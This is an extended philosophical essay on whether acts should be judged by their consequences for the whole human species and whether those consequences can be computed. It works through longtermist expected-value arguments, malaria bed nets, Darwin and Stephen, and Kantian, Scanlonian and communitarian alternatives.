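# Judging actions by their consequences for the human species, and whether the judgement can be computed

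## What is being judged, and three ways the judgement could fail

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong only because of the value of its consequences. Many consequentialists count the consequences for everyone, wherever and whenever they live, so they think the rightness of a small decision today depends on how it affects the human species for as long as the species lasts. Other philosophers think morality is about what people owe to particular persons and communities. A more practical objection is that nobody could work out the consequences for the whole species, even if that were the right way to judge an act. People who raise this objection can mean quite different difficulties, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

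One decision can illustrate most of this. A donor must decide whether to spend a few thousand dollars on insecticide-treated bed nets for a region with malaria. The case for the nets looks simple, since malaria killed 634,000 people in 2025, including 464,000 children under five, according to World Health Organization estimates reported by allAfrica (2026). The later effects of saving a child are much less simple. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, who used this case in a talk in October 2020, pointed out that a child who survives will probably have children too, which increases the size of later generations. But parents tend to have fewer children where fewer die, which has the opposite effect. Greaves did not know which effect is larger, or whether a larger population would mean more conflict, faster growth or a higher risk of human extinction. People who get health care from foreign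 charities may also press their own governments less hard for it. And someone saved by a net, or that person's great-grandchild, may invent something.

### Four kinds of moral theory

Consequentialists can disagree about which consequences are good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* counts someone as a consequentialist whether they think the whole point of morality is to spread happiness, to create freedom, or to promote the survival of the species. The best-known version is utilitarianism, which holds that the good is well-being. Its classic proponents, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, held that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater total of good minus bad than anything else the agent could have done.

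Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the standard example of a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for the organs. Most deontologists would forbid the killing even if it prevented several other killings. Promises are a milder example. If the donor has already promised the money to a friend, a deontologist may think the promise is reason enough to give it to the friend, while a classic utilitarian cares about the promise only because of the consequences of breaking it.

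Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that individuals object one at a time and on their own behalf, so many small complaints do not add up to outweigh one person's large one. A child's claim not to die of malaria is therefore compared with each later person's claim to a slight benefit, one at a time, and not with the sum of those benefits to millions of people.

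Virtue ethicists start from character, and hold that paying for the nets is good because it would be charitable or benevolent. They and deontologists also care about results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) observes that any plausible theory addresses consequences, and a benevolent donor would care whether the nets worked. But only consequentialists have no other basis for judging an act when its consequences are unclear.

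### Whose consequences

Nothing in the definition of consequentialism fixes the group over which to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven separate claims, and the claim that consequences for everyone matter is only one of them. A person could drop it, count only the effects on present people or on one society, and still be a consequentialist. (The species is itself a limited group by the classic standard, which takes in all sentient beings.)

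For the donor, the narrowest count covers one child, who does or does not catch malaria. A count over the community includes more. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, published an analysis of net distribution in 2012 that, as Greaves describes it, basically counted the deaths of young children that the nets averted. By 2020 the analysis also covered stillbirths, non-fatal illness and savings on treatment, as well as two harms, the loss of natural immunity and the spread of mosquitoes that resist insecticide. None of these counts includes the size of the population ten generations later. A species-level judgement does, because it rests on an act's effects on all of humanity, present and future.

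### What "good for the species" can mean

The plainest meaning is that humans survive. Even this requires deciding what counts as human. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) describes a future with no human organisms but billions of minds running on computers. These minds were derived long before from scans of human beings and are still psychologically much like them. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but many people would hesitate to class that future with one in which the planet is dead.

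Total welfare, by contrast, is the sum of how well life goes for everyone who will ever live, with bad lives counted as negative amounts. The most common argument for making the prevention of extinction a global priority is based on this sum. As *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) describes it, extinction would be so bad because so many people who would have lived good and happy lives never will. Sidgwick called ending humanity "the greatest of conceivable crimes". But if future lives hold more misery than happiness, every extra century lowers the total.

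Ranking futures by how long the species survives can also give a different result from ranking them by total welfare when all the lives are good. Suppose one billion people are alive at any time for a million years, or ten billion for 200,000 years, and a year of life is equally good in both cases. The first future is better by the standard of survival because it lasts five times as long, but the second has twice the total welfare because it contains twice as many years of life (2 × 10¹⁵ against 10¹⁵).

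The judgement could also treat the continuation of humanity as valuable in itself. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that this would maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the appropriate response to that value. Fanciullo reports that Frick has in mind the kind of value that wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures have. Mogensen notes that this fits a common attitude rather well, since most people want humanity to continue indefinitely but have no wish for the largest population the planet could hold at any one time.

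According to Mogensen's summary, Frick thinks the value lies in humanity's unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. If that is right, descendants who lost those capacities would continue the species without preserving what Frick wants to preserve. The paper *‘Humanity’* makes the related point that most people, when pressed, use the word to mean something closer to a corporate entity, independent of its parts, than simply all living humans. Not everyone thinks this entity deserves preserving. Mogensen cites Robert Nozick, who wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy.

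The choice of meaning matters in practice for the donor. Suppose the nets indirectly lead to an extra million people in the year 3000. This would greatly affect the total but hardly affect humanity's final value, unless those people made humanity's continuation more or less secure.

### Actual and expected consequences

Now suppose the donor gives $100 to a group called Malaria Aid, which secretly spreads malaria and uses the money to cause an outbreak. In this example, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fraud deceives even the Better Business Bureau. If actual consequences determine rightness, the donor did wrong. Some consequentialists accept this but say the donor is not to blame. Others find it absurd and say that rightness depends on the consequences it was reasonable to expect.

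The usual way to make "reasonable to expect" precise is to use expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an act could lead to outcomes with values v₁, v₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, its expected value is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … . Suppose one programme is certain to save two children, and another has a one-in-ten chance of saving thirty and otherwise saves nobody. Counting each child saved as one unit, the first has an expected value of 2 and the second of 0.1 × 30 = 3. A donor who maximises expected value picks the second, knowing that it will probably save nobody. The probabilities describe what the donor has reason to believe, so the victim of the Malaria Aid fraud may have chosen the act with the highest expected value even though the donation paid for an outbreak.

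This question is easily confused with whether a moral principle is a criterion of rightness or a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can tell that it is. A decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but golfers do not calculate forces before they swing. Similarly, the donor might believe that total consequences make a gift right or wrong, but choose by following the advice of a good charity evaluator. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all denied that people should constantly calculate consequences. Some consequentialists treat expected value as the criterion of rightness, while others treat it only as a decision procedure, a sensible way to aim for the best actual result.

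### Three obstacles

The same encyclopedia entry gives the familiar objection that utilitarians seem to require agents to calculate all the consequences of each act, for every person and for all time, which is impossible. It could be impossible for at least three reasons, which are easier to distinguish in small artificial cases than in real ones. In one such case, a rich friend will match the donor's gift if a machine shows heads, and the donor wants to know beforehand whether it will show heads.

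**The coin machine.** The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains probability using a machine that tosses a coin so precisely that it lands the same way every time. The donor does not know which way. The only obstacle is *missing information*, since there is nothing to calculate and a single trial toss would settle the question.

**The dial machine.** A dial points to a number between 0 and 1. The machine doubles the number, drops any whole part, and repeats this thirty times. It shows heads if the result is below one half. The donor can read the dial to six decimal places and do the arithmetic with a pencil, but still can't predict the result. The reading may be off by half a millionth, and each round doubles the error, so after twenty rounds the true number could be anywhere on the dial. This is *unpredictability*, where small errors in the facts grow until they make the forecast useless.

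The dial, like the coin machine, is only a case of missing information, since a donor who knew the setting exactly could work out the answer. But more information helps much less with the dial. Observing the coin machine once is enough for ever, whereas reading the dial ten times more precisely lets the donor predict only about three more rounds. Ordinary coin tosses are like the dial, because slight differences in how the hand moves decide the result.

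The **list machine** displays a thousand random 320-digit whole numbers and the total of a selection that its maker keeps secret. It shows heads if that selection includes the first number on the list. The numbers are so long that almost certainly only one selection gives that total, so the display contains everything the donor needs. The numbers are also exact, so there is no error that could grow. But there are about 10³⁰¹ selections to try. Faster methods than trying them all exist, but nobody has one that is guaranteed to be quick on every such list. This obstacle, where the facts are available but the calculation is too long, is called *intractability*.

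The decision about the nets may involve all of these at once. The donor may not know whether families in the district already have nets, or whether the charity is honest, but somebody could find out. The question of who will meet whom because one more child lived, and who will be born as a result, looks more like the dial. James Lenman's well-known objection that nobody can know an act's long-run effects involves both kinds of problem. Even with a perfect record of the present and perfect laws of social change, the donor might still face a calculation that no computer could finish, because it would have to compare centuries of consequences for every possible use of the money.

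Probabilities help with some of this. A donor who cannot tell how the coin machine is set can call it fifty-fifty and still make a decision, and can do the same with the dial. It is less clear that this would work for the nets, since Greaves felt "thoroughly clueless" about the sign of their effects on the far future, let alone the size. For the list machine, fifty-fifty would fairly describe the donor's state of mind, but the numbers on the display already determine the answer, and a perfect reasoner looking at them would have no doubt. Using expected value doesn't avoid the arithmetic either, because someone still has to calculate the expected values.

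## The case for judging acts by what happens to the whole species

Calculating an act's consequences for everyone who will ever live is such a large task that its defenders need a good reason for wanting the answer. Some Victorian evolutionists looked for that reason in biology, and hoped that a society's health would be easier to judge than its total happiness. Present-day longtermists, who consider effects on the far future a chief concern of morality or even the chief concern, point to the number of people who may live later. Their argument is much stronger, but it depends on premises about time, population and human fertility that people can reasonably doubt.

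### Darwin, Stephen and the health of society

Charles Darwin (1871), in *The Descent of Man*, suggested that the test of morality should be the "general good or welfare of the community" rather than its happiness. He defined the general good as the means of rearing as many individuals as possible in full vigour and health, with all their faculties perfect, under the conditions they live in. Eugenicists later found this kind of language useful. Darwin thought that the social instincts of humans and other animals had developed by the same steps, so one definition ought to cover both, and it seemed absurd to him to say that animals had acquired theirs for the sake of happiness. He held this view tentatively, and he expected welfare and happiness to coincide most of the time, because a contented tribe flourishes better than a miserable one. His test also applied to a community. Although his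 later text mentions the species in passing, extending the test to the welfare of all humanity is a further step.

Leslie Stephen developed the idea into a theory in *The Science of Ethics* (1882). Stephen began as a follower of Mill and never gave up the view that crime is bad because it causes misery. But he objected that nobody can add up happiness without first knowing what sort of society is in question. The direct harm of a murder, for example, is the victim's pain, and a strict calculation has to set the murderer's pleasure against it. Much of the remaining harm is the shock to everyone's sense of security. That shock occurs only where people already expect to be safe, which they might not have done in an early society without police. The sum therefore depends on the social order and the kinds of character that go with it, both of which change.

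Stephen compared this with advice to one person. Someone who doesn't know how a body works can do little with "Get the most pleasure", but can follow the rule "Preserve health". He thought morality should likewise aim at the health of the social organism, the condition that tends to keep a society going. This has some appeal as a way to avoid the calculation, since a doctor can often tell that a patient is well without adding up the patient's pleasures.

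In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick gave two reasons for rejecting preservation as the ultimate aim of morality. The first was that two societies equally likely to last may differ greatly in happiness. Enjoying art does not keep anyone alive, and much of refined morality is about preventing pains that threaten neither the sufferer's life nor the society's. Sidgwick agreed that preservation is morality's most indispensable function, and was perhaps almost its only one when survival was a struggle, but he saw no sense in making existence ever more secure without also making it more desirable. His second reason was that the processes of a living body, considered purely as movements of matter, are neither good nor bad. He concluded that whatever is ultimately desirable about human life must lie in consciousness.

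His other reason was that social health is no easier to measure. Stephen himself had called the sociology of the day a "collection of unverified guesses and vague generalisations". A reviewer in The Spectator similarly complained in June 1882 that the theory assumes people can judge what makes a society healthy better than they can judge what is moral. Better social science could in principle answer this objection, but not the one about happiness.

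In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) sharpens the objection about happiness. If people went on being born indefinitely, but every life was miserable and none could ever improve, it would seem better for humanity to die out gently. Now suppose every life is just barely not worth living, and we change the lives one at a time to be just barely worth living. Someone who cares only about welfare will say that survival becomes better than extinction when the balance of welfare turns positive. Someone who also gives weight to survival itself, as Frick does, seems committed to saying this happens earlier, and so to favouring some futures in which the bad outweighs the good. Fanciullo finds this implausible. The objection looks less damaging if the extra weight is small, since anyone who values two things will sometimes accept a little less of one to get more of the other, but it is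 much harder to defend valuing survival regardless of how people live.

### Why natural selection sets no standard

Darwin was certain that the social instincts had developed for the good of the community. Biologists grew much more doubtful about such explanations after George C. Williams attacked them in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). Suppose most birds on an island lay two eggs when food is short, which keeps the flock from starving, and a few lay four. If the four-egg birds raise more young, their habit spreads, even though it makes the flock more likely to starve. Prosocial World's *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* explains that selection depends on doing better than others nearby, so many adaptations are bad for the group or the species.

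Williams accepted that adaptations for the good of a group were possible. According to Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, his claim was empirical: selection within groups almost always overwhelms selection between them. Boomsma, in a fiftieth-anniversary assessment that The Evolution and Medicine Review quotes with approval, finds Williams's book as valid as ever. Sober and Wilson disagree with Williams about group selection in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*. Even if they are right, group selection gives little support to judging acts by their consequences for the whole species, because a trait that spreads when one group beats another is good for the winners but may be terrible for the losers, who belong to the same species.

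Even if selection did work for the good of species, it wouldn't follow that people ought to. Evolution has presumably given people both sympathy and a readiness to fight strangers, and we can't work out which to encourage from the fact that both spread. Sidgwick argued similarly in *The Theory of Evolution in Its Application to Practice* (1876) that if all moral principles evolved, we can't tell the true ones from the false ones by whether they evolved. Stephen saw part of the difficulty, since he distinguished the cause of moral conduct from a reason for it and asked when the cause would also be a reason. So people who want the species to survive have to say what would be good about its survival, and a utilitarian would say it is the welfare of the people in it.

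### The argument from the size of the future

Longtermists argue that a person's welfare counts equally whenever the person lives. Far more people may live later than are alive now, and some present acts change how well those people will live, or whether they will live at all. Longtermists conclude that, for those acts, the effects on the future of the species outweigh all other effects.

**Equal weight.** Economists use the term "pure time preference" for counting welfare less merely because it comes later. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) reports that moral philosophers almost universally set it at zero. Economists are more divided, with 38% of the specialists in one survey favouring zero. Zero is attractive because a child who dies of malaria in a hundred years will suffer no less than a child who dies this year. Some philosophers do let people favour their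 own contemporaries, much as parents favour their own children.

The argument depends heavily on giving future lives the same weight as present ones. Suppose ten billion people live in each century for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁷ lives. If each year's lives count 1% less than the previous year's, the total falls to the equivalent of about ten billion lives, not much more than the number of people alive today. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument.

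*Homo sapiens* has existed for over 200,000 years, and estimates of how long a mammal species typically lasts range from half a million to six million years. The Earth may stay habitable for about another billion. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument calculates that even a 0.1% chance of lasting that billion years, at ten billion lives a century, yields 10¹⁴ expected lives.

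Pessimism about extinction makes less difference than one might expect, since a 50% chance of having no future at all only halves the expected number of future lives. The number could still be fairly small if a high risk never went away. At a steady 1% risk of extinction per century, humanity would last about a hundred centuries on average, which is 10¹² lives at the same population. But the expected number stays that low only if one is nearly certain that the risk will never fall.

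The effects of present acts may fade so quickly that the near future still dominates in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis, and they think it is true of some decisions. Christian Tarsney has modelled how fast effects fade. Greaves and MacAskill respond by looking for *persistent states*, which tend to last for an extremely long time once the world has entered them. An act that changes the chance of entering a better or worse persistent state has lasting expected effects. Extinction is the obvious example, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again.

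A donor who sees no good opportunity today could also pay for research or invest the money for later. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, and by 1990 Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. Someone who rejects the argument because there is nothing useful to fund would have to show that no useful opportunity exists now and that none is likely to appear.

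Derek Parfit's 1984 comparison shows why extinction matters so much here. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) presents it with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. If only the people now alive count, the larger difference is between the first two. In a world of eight billion people, the second outcome kills 7.92 billion, and the third kills only 80 million more. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was nevertheless much greater, because it includes everyone who would have lived afterwards. If that is 10¹⁴ people, it is more than twelve thousand times the difference between the first two.

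Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that total utilitarianism implies that people should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Settling it sooner matters too, but he estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. His term "existential risk" covers extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

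The conclusion that Greaves and MacAskill draw is narrower than the slogan that the future matters most. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend money to do good or which career to choose, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does far more good there than in the near future. "Far" means beyond about a hundred years. For trivial choices, such as whether to go shopping, they think the unforeseeable effects plausibly cancel out in expectation. Their main claim is also about how good the options are, and it takes consequentialism, or some other link between goodness and duty, to turn it into a verdict of right or wrong. (They argue separately that plausible non-consequentialist theories lead to a similar verdict.)

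Sidgwick agreed about equal weight but was far more cautious in practice. He advised utilitarians thinking of departing from accepted morality to consider mainly the immediate consequences.

### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill take the cost of saving a life with bed nets as about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives in the near future. They compare this with spending on pandemics. Combining two published estimates, they put the chance that a pandemic wipes out humanity in the next hundred years at 1 in 22,000, and they assume that $250 billion spent on health systems would reduce that chance by a hundredth. The reduction in the probability of extinction for each $100 is then

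1/22,000 × 0.01 × 100/250,000,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶.

They calculate expected lives by multiplying by the expected number of people still to come. Their main estimate of that number is 10²⁴, so $100 yields about 180 million lives, which they round to 200 million. They repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, the latter allowing for only a million years on Earth.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
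|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The result depends mostly on the number of future lives. Pandemic spending matches the nets at about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ future lives, and any higher number favours pandemic spending. The other inputs are also uncertain, but their ranges are smaller. If the risk of an extinction-level pandemic were 1 in 600,000, the lowest of the published estimates, $100 would still yield about seven million lives on the main estimate. Reducing the number of future lives from 10²⁴ to 10¹⁴ divides every answer by ten billion.

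The figure of 10²⁴ depends on large futures that may be quite unlikely. In one scenario, biological humans fill the solar system, with 10²⁷ lives in total, and a 0.1% chance of that is enough to give 10²⁴ expected lives. For readers who put no weight on space settlement or conscious computers, only the last column applies, and there only spending on AI clearly beats the nets. The AI row assumes at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill think these figures are conservative, but say there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide them. So if the future is confined to the Earth, the case depends heavily on a judgement about AI.

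The comparison also leaves out the nets' effects on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill allow that nets might be the best way of improving it, though they think this unlikely. An individual's donation to reduce pandemic risk also has a strangely small effect. The $4,000 that would save one child would lower the probability of extinction by about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

### People who would never be born

These sums count a life that never begins as a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for particular people who exist or will exist anyway, and nobody is worse off for never having been born. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, $100 spent on pandemics saves about 1.5 millionths of a life by preventing extinction, or one life for roughly $70 million. Health systems would also prevent smaller outbreaks, which would lower the cost per life. Under the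 assumptions about AI, $100 saves 0.008 lives, about a third of what the nets save.

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* argues that billions of premature deaths would be a vast harm on any view, so even a fairly small reduction in the risk might be highly cost-effective. That may be so, but the reason would then be the harm to people alive today, which doesn't depend on the species' later history.

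Greaves and MacAskill reply that some acts improve the future without changing how many people live in it. Their example is an authoritarian leader who uses superintelligent AI to make one ideology permanent. Billions of people live either way, but how well they live depends on whether the leader succeeds. A strict person-affecting view cannot compare even these two futures, because different people would be born in each, so no individual can complain of being worse off. Greaves and MacAskill think this makes the view implausible. Wider versions of the view match the people in one future with people in the other and compare how well they live.

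This is a good reply, since hardly anyone would be indifferent between the two futures just because different people live in them. But while it gives a reason to prevent a lasting tyranny, it gives none to prevent extinction for the sake of people who would otherwise never exist.

It is also uncertain whether future lives will be good on balance. Greaves and MacAskill assume that they will be when they argue for preventing extinction. According to Mogensen, Parfit returned to the question in 2011 and leaned towards thinking the future worth having, but wrote only that our descendants "might" make it very good. Other philosophers expect the suffering of animals at human hands to outweigh the good. If they are right and animals count, the asteroid and pandemic spending does harm in the far future. The argument also adds up benefits to different people, and according to Heikkinen, the priority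 of the future depends on this too.

### Whether a smaller catastrophe would also last

Parfit's comparison assumes that the surviving 1% would repopulate the world. Alexandrie and Eden call this assumption Recovery, and they tested it against the models economists use to explain how many children people have. For the sake of argument, they accept that each good life adds the same value whenever someone lives it, and that most lives are still to come.

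The argument begins with governments that care only about people now alive and divide a budget among several risks. They spend money where it saves the most present lives, and because returns diminish, they reach a point where an extra dollar saves the same number whichever risk it is spent on. Let *u* be the fraction of the present population that a catastrophe would kill, and *c* the amount by which an extra dollar lowers its probability. Then *c* × *u* is the same for every risk, so *c* is proportional to 1/*u*. Now let *w* be the fraction of all present and future lives that the catastrophe would remove. A philanthropist who cares about every generation gains *c* × *w* from the extra dollar, which is proportional to *w*/*u*.

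Extinction removes everyone in both counts, so its ratio is 1. A plague that kills half the world has a ratio near 0 if the population soon recovers, and 1 if the population permanently stays at half the size it would otherwise have been. Preventing extinction is therefore the best value for money among these risks only if populations recover at least in part, as Alexandrie and Eden say in a later summary.

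Whether they recover depends on why people have children:

- **Social norms.** If custom fixes the size of families, the survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway and the loss is never made up. The ratio is 1 for a catastrophe of any size.
- **Malthus.** If natural resources limit the population, survivors have more land each, become richer and have more children until they reach the limit again. Recovery holds. But most economists think the model explains modern fertility badly, since birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen. It could become relevant again if growth one day ran into limits on land or energy.
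- **Barro and Becker.** In this standard economic model, parents value both children and consumption. A plague leaves more machines and land per worker, which raises wages. Higher income lets people afford more children, but higher wages also make time away from work more expensive. With the usual parameter values, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13% and shrinks further after larger ones. The ratio is highest for a loss of around 35%. Alexandrie and Eden warn against concluding more from this than that ratios above 1 are possible.

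Another argument doesn't depend on those parameter values. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the people and destroys half the capital. Each survivor has as much capital to work with as before, so wages don't change, and in the economic models neither does the number of children per family. The population therefore stays half as large as it would have been, and preventing the war has a ratio of 1, the same as preventing extinction. (This ignores the possibility that a smaller population would invent less.) Even in the Malthusian model, there is an alternative to saving lives, because preventing the permanent loss of farmland would permanently raise the number of people the Earth can feed.

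Alexandrie and Eden also describe something a donor could buy. A bed net programme saves a life for about $5,000, and another $40,000 gives that person an average share of the world's capital. At $45,000 a life, $100 saves 0.0022 lives. If the population then stays larger in the same proportion for ever, and 10²⁴ people are still to come, $100 adds

0.0022 × 10²⁴ / (8 × 10⁹) = 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives,

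which is over a thousand times the pandemic figure. The size of the future appears in both figures and cancels out when one compares them, so the result depends on how long the increase lasts. On these numbers, each person saved adds about 125 trillion later lives, because the population remains larger by one part in eight billion for as long as there are people anywhere. Alexandrie and Eden do not take the estimate literally. It needs the Barro–Becker model to hold indefinitely, and they name cloning and mind-uploading among the things that could upset it.

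Their general framework also has a weak point, because it assumes that governments already spend sensibly when only present lives are counted. If governments neglect extinction risk even by that standard, an extra dollar spent reducing it does more good than the ratio suggests.

All of this is consistent with judging acts by their effects on the species, and the example of the nets and capital even relies on judging them that way. But it means that anyone who does so can't just concentrate on extinction and treat every smaller disaster as temporary. The donor would have to ask whether saving a child this year makes the population permanently larger, which depends on how many children people choose to have centuries from now.

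## The case for judging acts by what is owed to persons and communities

A donor who decides about the nets by asking what people owe one another can ignore most of those centuries. The child has a claim to help, and so does the friend the donor promised the money to. Philosophers who start from such claims disagree about their source. Kantians and contractualists think people have them simply because they are persons, while communitarians think some of the strongest come from belonging to a family, a country or a shared way of life. Several philosophers who refuse to add up welfare still want humanity to survive, and have had to find other reasons.

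### Persons

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued that people must always treat humanity, in themselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant the rational nature that each person has, not the species. One of his examples is a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. The lender could not agree to the loan if he knew the man's intention, so the man is merely using him. Kant also held that a person, unlike a thing with a price, cannot be replaced by an equivalent.

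This verdict hardly depends on forecasts, because the borrower wrongs the lender whatever the money later leads to. In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1973) quotes Kant's remark that someone "inexperienced regarding the course of the world" can still know how to act morally. Applying a rule may also take a lot of calculation, but applying this one does not require predicting the next thousand years.

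John Rawls made a related objection to utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). One person can sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later, because the person who suffers is also the one who benefits. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if everyone's desires belonged to a single person, and so let larger gains to some make up for losses to others, even though the people who lose are not the ones who gain. He concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Philosophers now call this the *separateness of persons*. It applies directly to the distant future, because people who make sacrifices for it will be dead before anyone benefits. Rawls worried that utilitarians might demand heavy sacrifices from poor generations for later, much richer ones, though he thought each generation owes its successors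 just institutions and a fair amount of savings.

A utilitarian can agree that gains to other people do not compensate the person who loses, and still think the gains outweigh the loss. Counting everyone's welfare equally is also a way of taking each person seriously, including each of the many who gain. Critics who point out that people are separate therefore also need to explain when a larger total of welfare fails to justify a loss.

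### One complaint at a time

Scanlon's contractualism has an explanation based on two restrictions, which Beard and Kaczmarek quote. Under the *Individualist Restriction*, a principle's justifiability depends only on individuals' reasons for objecting to it and to the alternatives, so people cannot pool their complaints. Under the *Impersonalist Restriction*, impersonal values are not grounds for rejecting a principle, so nobody can object merely that the world would contain less good.

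Scanlon's best-known example, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is about Jones, who is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station after equipment fell on his arm. It is giving him extremely painful shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Suppose each viewer would lose one unit of welfare from the interruption, and Jones would lose a million from waiting until the match ends. A utilitarian would free Jones if fewer than a million people were watching and leave him there if more were. Scanlon compares Jones with one viewer at a time. Jones has by far the stronger complaint in every comparison, so the size of the audience never matters.

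The number of people is harder to ignore when a rescuer can save either one person or five. All six stand to lose their lives, so comparing their claims in pairs only produces ties. Scanlon argued that if a rescuer treated a choice between saving one person and saving two like a choice between one and one, the additional person could complain that their life had made no difference to the decision. Because this is an individual's complaint, he thought numbers could break a tie between equally serious claims. He was more tentative about cases where each person in the larger group would lose something slightly less serious than a life, such as a leg.

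The restriction makes a large difference to the donor. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $4,000 spent on pandemics lowers the probability of extinction by about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, so it lowers each living person's risk of dying that way by the same amount. Suppose the same $4,000 would buy malaria nets for a thousand children and save one of them. Each child's risk of death falls by one in a thousand, which is over a hundred billion times as much. If we compare people one at a time, each child has a much stronger claim to the money, even if spending it on pandemics has a far higher total expected benefit. This assumes we should compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will die. Some contractualists instead compare the losses people end up with, and by that measure a death in a pandemic is as serious as a death from malaria.

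### Communities

Kant, Rawls and Scanlon don't give anyone a stronger claim to a person's help just for being that person's daughter or fellow citizen. Yet most parents would pay for their own child's schooling even if the money could do more for a stranger's child, and few people would blame them. Communitarians think such relationships themselves create duties. On their view, a parent who looks after a child in order to contribute to the good of mankind has misunderstood what parents owe their children.

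Alasdair MacIntyre made a case for this kind of loyalty in his lecture *Is Patriotism a Virtue?* (1984). Someone who supports their country because it is the champion of civilisation is really loyal to civilisation, and ought to change sides if another country served it better. A patriot is loyal to one particular country because it is their own. MacIntyre's argument that this could be a virtue goes roughly as follows:

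1. People learn morality only in the form that some particular community practises.
2. What justifies moral rules is the goods that people enjoy by living together under them, and these are always the goods of a particular community's life.
3. People generally stay moral only with the support of a community, whose other members expect it of them and correct them.
4. Somebody cut off from their community would therefore be unlikely to flourish as a moral agent, so loyalty to it is something that morality depends on.

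The conclusion conflicts with impartial morality when, for example, two communities need the same scarce resource to survive. An impartial judge would tell them to divide it fairly, whereas a patriot must be ready to fight for their own community. MacIntyre admitted that this was dangerous, because a patriot must exempt something about the nation from criticism. He thought the exemption covered the nation as a continuing project, not its government's current actions, so Adam von Trott could plot against Hitler as a German patriot.

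Impartialists can reply that how people learn something doesn't settle what makes it true. A child learns arithmetic from one teacher in one language, but the answers are the same elsewhere. This reply answers step 1, but the other steps are harder to dismiss. Friendship and family life are clearly goods that people enjoy only with particular others, and an impartialist needs some account of the duties that go with them.

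Robert Goodin argued in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) that duties to fellow citizens are a way of carrying out general duties to everyone. He compared them to a doctor's duties in a hospital. Patients do better if each has a particular doctor than if every doctor divides their time equally among all the patients, so a doctor's special duty to one patient is a way of carrying out a general duty to all of them. Similarly, each state has the task of protecting its own people. It follows that a refugee whom no state protects is everyone's responsibility.

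Bernard Williams objected to this kind of reasoning. If a man who can save only one of two drowning people has to reflect that morality permits him to choose his wife, he has had "one thought too many". Impartialists usually answer by distinguishing a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. They say the husband should just save her, and the justification explains why it is good for people to have such attachments. This seems a reasonable answer to the charge of coldness, but it does not settle the dispute over the scarce resource. It also brings back some of the calculation, because if the general duty behind Goodin's assignments is utilitarian, somebody has to work out which assignment of duties is best for everyone, including people not yet born.

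### Scheffler on why later people matter to us

Communities usually outlast their members, and the members usually want them to. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) bases an argument about the whole species on similar attitudes. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after one's own death. He asks how you would react if you knew that you would live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after you died. He expects that most people would be deeply dismayed, and that few would weigh the end of all joy and love against the end of all torture and misery to decide whether the news was bad. He infers that people care about more than getting the best consequences. In a footnote he considers whether they might just be assuming that the losses are larger, but he doesn't find this very plausible.

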